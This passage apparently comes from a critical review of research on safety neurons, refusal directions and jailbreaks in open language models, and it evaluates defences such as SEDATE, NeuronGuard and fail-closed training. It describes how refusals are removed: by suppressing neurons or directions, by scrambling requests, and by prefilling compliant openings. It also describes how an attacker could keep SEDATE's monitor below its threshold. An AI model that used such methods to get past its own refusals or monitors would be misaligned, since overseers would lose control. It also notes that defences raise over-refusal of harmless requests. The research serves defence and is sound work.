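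The judge was instructed to classify incoherent text as non-aggressive, so this collapse lowered the score. Lee and colleagues recognise that the model had not become safer. But their graphs don't separate refusals from broken answers, so a low score elsewhere could come from either. Masking 10% of the neurons, by contrast, left the example answers coherent.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studies this problem by changing one neuron at a time. The method adds a multiple $t$ of the neuron's direction $w_u$ to the residual stream $h$. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so the change in its direction matters more than the change in its length. If $w_u$ starts out perpendicular to $h$, as it nearly did for most of the neurons tested, the angle $\theta$ between the altered stream and $w_u$ follows from the size of the addition relative to the stream:

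$$g = \frac{t\,\|w_u\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

A small addition does nothing, and a very large one makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. For some neurons, an addition between these sizes changes a behaviour. Liu calls this range the control window, and it exists only if the behaviour changes before the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical.

Refusal typically gave way at a cosine of about 0.45. By the formula, that corresponds to $g \approx 0.5$, meaning the addition was about half as long as the stream. In seven of the eight models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the text collapsed when $g$ reached about 1.4 to 1.8 on average, which left room for refusal to give way before the text collapsed. In the eighth, Gemma-3-4B, the text collapsed at about 0.3, before refusal would have given way.

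The theory predicts collapse better than it predicts control. Liu predicted whether each of 15 new neurons would have a window and was correct for 11, but guessing that every neuron had one would have been correct for 10. The predicted points of collapse were off by 0.14 on average, measured as a cosine.

The experiments also include the kind of control that the aggression study lacked. Changing one neuron in Llama could make the model multiply when asked to add, but comparable changes to ten random neurons from the same layer never did. The model still added correctly after those changes, so they had not simply broken it.

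Liu also checks separately whether the model refuses, whether its text is coherent, and whether the answer contains usable instructions. One Llama neuron got the model to answer 62% of 24 harmful requests coherently, but none of the answers contained anything usable. Only three of the six Llama neurons in this test led to substantial amounts of usable content. A model can therefore stop refusing without giving much help, and the aggression score counts usable and unusable answers the same way.

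These thresholds don't apply directly to an experiment that alters thousands of neurons at once. But altering a larger percentage of neurons also changes the residual stream more, so a control window would produce roughly this rise in aggression followed by collapse. In that case, the peaks in the graphs partly reflect how strongly the researchers intervened on each model. Comparing the vulnerability of different models or layers would require equally strong interventions, and altering equal percentages of neurons doesn't guarantee that.

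### A shared set of neurons in seven languages

SEDATE, a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues, fixes the clearest fault in AAPE. It keeps the entropy score but selects a neuron only if the neuron activates more on aggressive text than on harmless text ($p_{u,a}>p_{u,n}$). This rule would exclude the neuron in the earlier example, which had rates of 0.3% and 12%.

They selected neurons separately in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, and kept those that qualified in all seven, which they call the cross-lingual core. If 1% of neurons were selected independently in each language, a particular neuron would appear in all seven sets with probability $0.01^7$, or one in 100 trillion. Even one shared neuron would therefore be very unlikely to occur by chance.

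The collections are not independent, however, because the researchers machine-translated the other six from English. The neurons could be consistent because they respond to the same subjects in every language, and the aggressive texts concern harmful uses of technology more than hostility. The paper also doesn't report how many neurons are in the core or how much the sets for different languages overlap, so the claim of a "largely language-invariant circuit" is hard to assess.

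SEDATE uses the core $S$ to decide when to intervene. At every token it computes the average positive activation of the core neurons:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{u\in S}\max(a_u,0)$$

The researchers set a threshold for $\alpha$ that only 1% of harmless validation texts exceed. When $\alpha$ is above the threshold, SEDATE turns the core neurons down partway and steers the residual stream towards its average on harmless text. If $\alpha$ stays high for too many tokens in a row, the system replaces the model's answer with a prewritten refusal.

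The table shows the effect on seven models. The middle column gives the change in the share of English answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe. The last column gives the change in ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely summaries of news articles match reference summaries. The unaltered models scored between 22 and 30.

| Model | Unsafe answers, change in percentage points | News summaries, change in score |
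|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −50.70 | −1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | −1.05 | −4.42 |
| Mistral-7B, base | −56.12 | −1.55 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | −40.12 | −3.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −32.26 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | −4.02 | −0.07 |
| Aya-expanse-8B, instruct | −3.85 | −5.24 |

The base models improved most, probably because they had little safety training and gave more unsafe answers to begin with. Mistral's instruct model also improved a lot. The trade-off looks poor for the Llama instruct model in English, where unsafe answers fell by about one percentage point but summary scores fell by almost a fifth. Its safety gain was larger in Japanese, at 14.6 points.

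The core also worked outside the data used to find it. Basu and colleagues tested it without changes on Arabic, Korean, Portuguese and Russian, and on four other collections of harmful requests. An automatic measure of harm still improved, though usually by less than in the original English tests. The neurons are therefore unlikely to respond only to quirks of the original texts.

Performance on most ordinary tasks, including mathematics and answering questions, hardly changed, but the news summaries got worse. According to Basu and colleagues, this is because reports of violence or crime can activate the aggression neurons. A journalist who describes a murder is not being aggressive, so the neurons seem to respond at least partly to violent or dangerous topics. If the neurons in the earlier study also respond to such topics, their selective activation is weak evidence that they cause aggression.

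The human evaluation is small, and the paper's interpretation of it is generous. Annotators compared 70 answers from SEDATE with answers from the same model prompted to behave responsibly. They judged SEDATE's answer at least as safe in 76% of cases and at least as coherent in 66%. Both figures include ties, so they don't show how often people preferred SEDATE. Annotators judged the other answer more coherent in the remaining 34%, so the evaluation only weakly supports the conclusion that SEDATE preserves coherence.

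SEDATE turns down the core neurons, steers the model along a direction taken from the whole residual stream, and uses a prewritten refusal that doesn't involve the model at all. The researchers never test these three interventions separately. If the refusal replaced most of the harmful answers, the unsafe rate would fall sharply even if turning down the neurons had no effect. The paper doesn't report how often the refusal appeared.

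The researchers also present the fall in $\alpha$ after the intervention as evidence that the intervention works. In Mistral's base model, the median $\alpha$ on aggressive English text dropped from about 0.135 to 0.045. But SEDATE had turned the core neurons down by half, which alone would reduce the median to about 0.068. About three quarters of the drop could therefore come directly from the edit, and that part doesn't show whether the model's text became less aggressive.

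The evidence that these neurons detect harmful text is stronger than the evidence that they produce it. SEDATE intervenes only when their activity is high, and it prevented many unsafe answers while leaving most ordinary tasks unaffected. Even the evidence for detection lacks a control, however. Harmful and ordinary text are so distinct that a random set of neurons with its own threshold might also detect some of the difference.

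The system returns the prewritten refusal only when the core neurons are active enough, so an attacker able to suppress those neurons could keep the signal below the threshold and prevent the refusal. Basu and colleagues describe the refusal as a safety floor that no attack on the neurons can bypass, but this is true only of its wording, which an attacker can't change by altering neurons.

A few more experiments could show what the core contributes. Researchers could compare the full SEDATE system with a version that lacks the prewritten refusal and a version that uses steering alone. They could also replace the core with random neurons from the same layers, recalibrate the threshold, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

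## How jailbreak research and neuron research compare

Jailbreakers and neuron researchers can both get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreakers change only the prompt, while neuron researchers can change the model's activations and leave the request plainly worded.

| | Jailbreak research | Neuron research |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers change | The prompt | Activations, and sometimes weights |
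| Access needed | Queries, and for some attacks an open model to practise on | Control of the model's internal computation |
| Models studied | Small open models up to frontier chatbots | Mostly open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters |
| Usual measure of success | A judge rules that the answer complies | Refusals or harmful answers change, ideally more than after a random intervention |
| What a result can show about RLHF | Whether refusals survive the inputs users can send | Which parts of the model produce refusals, and which abilities training left in place |

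Neither kind of research isolates the effect of RLHF in a frontier model. Jailbreak tests of hosted models measure the combined effect of training and filters. Neuron studies leave out the filters, but most use small models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied the internals of their own frontier models, but outsiders can't repeat those experiments.

The same number can also be better evidence in one field than in the other. An attacker can try 80 settings and keep the best, so the 36% that Lee and colleagues got from Qwen is a reasonable measure of the model's vulnerability if it holds up on new requests. But it is weak evidence about what the altered neurons normally do.

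### Whether editing neurons shows that RLHF is insufficient

Lee and colleagues conclude that external safety mechanisms such as RLHF "cannot guarantee complete defense" and that developers need safeguards inside the model. The first claim is true, but jailbreaks had already shown it, and they require much less access to the model than neuron research does.

Editing neurons is also an odd test of RLHF. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model's answers to prompts, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, score highly. Editing activations produces a different model, $\pi_{\theta,e}(y\mid x)$, where $e$ is the edit. Standard RLHF never samples answers from the edited model, so nothing in its objective makes refusals survive the edit. Someone with enough control could even overwrite the model's final word probabilities, and no training could prevent that. A model's failure under unlimited editing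 is therefore not evidence of how well its developer trained it. The size of the smallest edit that stops the model from refusing is more informative.

Lee and colleagues' finding matters most for open-weight models, where anyone can make such edits. Even there, harmful fine-tuning is an easy alternative and would probably remove an internal safeguard too. For a hosted model, the finding matters if someone steals the weights, if the company lets customers control activations, or if a prompt can produce the same internal change as an edit. Some evidence suggests that neuron attacks can help against hosted models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that NeuroStrike, an earlier attack that suppresses safety neurons, also had high success when the attacker could not see inside the target.

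The company that hosts a model has access to its activations, so neuron research may be more useful to that company than to the people attacking its model. The company could monitor the activations for signs of harm, as Basu and colleagues do with their aggression neurons, and users could not switch the monitor off. Whether this would work depends on how jailbreak prompts affect the activations.

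### What jailbreak prompts change inside a model

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, asked whether different jailbreaks change a model's activations in the same way. They used 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type $j$ that worked, they took $n$ requests $x_i$ and compared the residual stream at the end of the instruction with and without the jailbreak:

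$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h\big(x_i \text{ with jailbreak } j\big) - h(x_i)\Big]$$

They call $v_j$ a jailbreak vector. In the four models they studied most closely, all the jailbreak vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. These were much less similar to a vector for happiness and to one for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak.

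The researchers then took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model processed them. The vector often came from a different type of jailbreak. The table shows how often the jailbreaks still worked. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 100%.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted, without its harmfulness part |
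|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped far more jailbreaks than a random vector of the same length. The random vector still stopped between 29% and 43% of them, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Even a vector built from computer-optimised gibberish stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

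This could still be less of a shared mechanism than it seems. Ball and colleagues also computed a harmfulness vector, the average difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In every model but MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed clearly away from the harmfulness vector, so subtracting a jailbreak vector adds harmfulness. The researchers had already shown that adding harmfulness makes a model refuse even harmless questions. Subtracting a jailbreak vector might therefore stop every type of jailbreak simply by making the model refuse more of everything. Ball and colleagues checked for side effects with exam questions, which are a poor test of over-refusal. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points for Vicuna and MPT, and by 16 for Qwen.

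With the harmfulness part removed (last column of the table), the vectors stopped far fewer jailbreaks in three of the models, so these jailbreaks seem to work largely by making requests appear less harmful. But the vectors still did better than random ones, by 17 to 65 percentage points, so the jailbreaks have something else in common. In MPT, removing the harmfulness part made little difference.

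Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, but a larger drop did not mean a more successful jailbreak. A jailbreak type called "poems" caused one of the largest drops but worked on Vicuna 13B only 33% of the time. One role-play prompt lowered the signal much less in Qwen but worked 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes detect the harm and comply anyway because following instructions takes priority, which is the competing-objectives explanation.

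Coalson and Hong provide a more direct test of cause and effect, though for only one model and one attack. An attack that scrambles the words of a request succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples, and it reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96%. When the researchers restored that activity, the attack never succeeded. Adding a random vector of the same size left the success rate at 80%. For this attack, the prompt had much the same effect as editing the model's internal activity. Restoring the refusal direction might also have made the model refuse scrambled harmless requests, so testing those would be a useful control.

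### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal mentioned earlier. They examined activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. Steering models along the harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction made them refuse without changing how harmful they took the instruction to be.

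Their finding that some jailbreaks lower only the refusal signal seems to conflict with Ball and colleagues' results, but Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector also causes refusals, so it may combine both signals. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead of using only the last one, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT. The two studies also used different jailbreaks, and both sets of results are compatible with there being more than one way to get past a refusal.

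Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal either, so the researchers used it to build a detector called Latent Guard. The paper's abstract reports that Latent Guard performed at least as well as the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 8B across different jailbreaks. It was especially good at catching jailbreaks that use persuasion and at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Jiao, Liu and colleagues build a similar detector in *LLM Safety From Within* by combining safety neurons from many layers. Neither detector requires changing the model. A company that sells fine-tuning could run such a detector on its customers' models.

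### Neurons that add up to a refusal

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, looked for the neurons that respond to harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna. (Chongwen Zhao, who led this team, is not the Jiachen Zhao who led the study of harmfulness and refusal.) The team ranked each neuron by $a_u\lVert w_u\rVert$, its activation times the length of its output weight vector. They kept the neurons that ranked in the top 2.5% of their layer on harmful requests and dropped those that were also important for harmless ones.

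They then added up the outputs of the remaining neurons and looked at which words the total made more likely. From about the tenth layer, harmful requests produced words such as "Impossible", "Ban" and "Cannot", while harmless ones produced words such as "Answer" and "Execute". In contrast, the highest-ranked neurons in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* promote food terms and closing brackets. That study selected neurons differently, but it also examined them one at a time, and neurons that look meaningless individually could still add up to a recognisable refusal.

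The difference between the two totals also controlled whether the models refused requests. Adding it in one direction made Llama-2 answer 99% of 100 harmful requests, and adding it in the other made it refuse all of 100 harmless ones. For Vicuna, the figures were 100% and 92%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which usually overstates an attack's success, but a language model that judged the answers also rated them as clearly harmful. Because the researchers add a single combined vector for each layer, the experiment is closer to steering along a direction than to switching individual neurons on or off, although they describe it as calibrating neurons.

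Their defence, SafeTuning, strengthens the same neurons. The researchers steer the model into refusing harmful requests, collect 300 of these refusals, and fine-tune only the top 3% of safety neurons and the weights that activate them. Because the model writes its own refusals, the training text stays close to its usual style. The abstract reports that SafeTuning consistently lowered attack success and outperformed four other defences. However, it concentrates refusal training in a small set of neurons, which might give an easier target to an attacker who can edit the model.

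### Training a model to refuse with neurons missing

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, take the opposite approach and try to spread refusal across more neurons. Their method works while a developer fine-tunes a model for some other task. In each layer, a simple classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the 5% of neurons that it relies on most as signs of harm count as safety-critical. The model then has to refuse harmful requests both normally and with those neurons set to zero. If $p$ is the normal model, $p_{\text{off}}$ is the model with the neurons off, and $y_r$ is a standard refusal, the safety loss on a harmful request $x$ is

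$$L = -\log p(y_r\mid x) - \log p_{\text{off}}(y_r\mid x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{off}}\,\|\,p\big)$$

The KL term keeps the two versions' predictions close together. The method refits the classifiers every 200 steps, so if refusal has moved to new neurons, training switches those off next. When the weight updates for the safety loss and the ordinary task point in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random.

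The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning to judge the sentiment of film reviews.

| Safety training added | Requests rewritten by a second model | Computer-optimised text | Safety neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 35% | 89% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 8% | 8% | 71% |
| Refusal training with neurons off as well, but no KL term | 10% | 11% | 78% |
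| Full method | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the protection against prompts. It does little against neuron removal, where the full method makes a very large difference. The researchers argue that switching neurons off forces others to learn to refuse. The third row is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because switching neurons off without the KL term did slightly worse than ordinary refusal training. The KL term seems essential. Testing a version with the KL term but no separate refusal loss for the switched-off model would show whether that loss is needed.

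Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Suppose a layer has $s$ safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability $\alpha$, and the defence covers a fraction $\rho$ of them. The chance of exploiting at least one then falls from $1-(1-\alpha)^s$ to $1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$. With 20 neurons, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it falls from 88% to 65%. If the KL divergence is small enough, this lowers the upper bound on attack success. But the calculation assumes the covered neurons are switched off so the attacker can't use them, and in the finished model they are on. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower success rate, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

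The method adds no computation when the finished model runs. Training took about 14 minutes on two H100 GPUs. Fitting the classifiers every 50 steps increased this to 44 minutes. Fitting them only every 800 steps saved a few minutes, but neuron removal then succeeded 26% of the time. Llama's accuracy on the sentiment task fell by only one percentage point, but Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 65% to 58%.

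Gao and colleagues built two adaptive attacks that remove neurons. In the first, which succeeded 9% of the time, the attacker finds and removes the current safety neurons in each of five rounds. In the second, which succeeded 5% of the time, the attacker uses a more flexible classifier to find neurons that the defence might have missed. Neither attack changes the prompt, so the near-zero success rates for jailbreaks don't show how the defence would do against prompts designed to beat it. The researchers also didn't test over-refusal. Sorting film reviews and solving sums would not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless questions, such as those about kitchen knives.

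### Making refusal survive the loss of one direction

Coalson and Hong work with directions instead of neurons. They call current models "fail-open" because suppressing one refusal direction is often enough to make a model comply, even if it has other refusal directions. A "fail-closed" model would still refuse with one direction suppressed.

Their training has ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to the list. They then remove all the listed directions from the residual stream and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the removal step is

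$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

Nothing is removed on harmless requests, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless. Most of the answers come from the model.

| Model | Attack success, average of six attacks | After training | XSTest requests answered | After training |
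|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but half of that average comes from ordinary requests that hardly any model refuses. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92% to 80%. The 50 test requests come from the same collection as the 200 used in training, so over-refusal could be worse on other harmless questions that sound alarming.

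Fail-closed training had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training, the best competing defence. The difference was not quite statistically significant. However, models trained with latent adversarial training answered fewer harmless requests, and the method needs about 11 passes through the model per update, compared with about two for fail-closed training and one for ordinary fine-tuning. On Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model, fail-closed training reduced attack success from 46.0% to 1.9% without making the model refuse more harmless requests.

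Coalson and Hong's prompt tests were more demanding than NeuronGuard's. For three of the six attacks, they optimised new prompts against each defended model. They also tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request on two models, where the defence cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% for Llama-2 and from 82% to 12% for Gemma-2-2B. They did not design a prompt attack to suppress all the refusal directions at once, which would be the natural way to attack this defence.

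Refusal became more redundant inside Llama-3. Removing all ten directions found in training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a model trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised attack success to 97%. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% but never eliminated all of them. The last five were barely active on harmful requests, so they may have contributed little. A new search of the finished model found another direction whose removal let 17% of harmful requests through.

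Neuron removal still worked after fail-closed training, but it did more damage. Three of the four original models tested complied with at least 85% of harmful requests before their accuracy on general tasks dropped by 8%. After the training, compliance passed 85% only once accuracy had fallen by about 19%. The researchers judged compliance in this test by how the answers began, so some answers counted as compliant may be nonsense from a damaged model.

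This kind of redundancy did little to protect Llama-3 once an answer was under way. The model had several ways to begin a refusal, and after training it was the most resistant of the five models to jailbreak prompts. But when the researchers supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, it continued with harmful content 84% to 88% of the time. The other models did so less often, three of them 5.5% of the time or less, and Coalson and Hong think some models will need separate training on such openings.

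Both defences could make refusals more robust in a hosted model, but neither was tested against harmful fine-tuning, which is the most important test for open-weight models.
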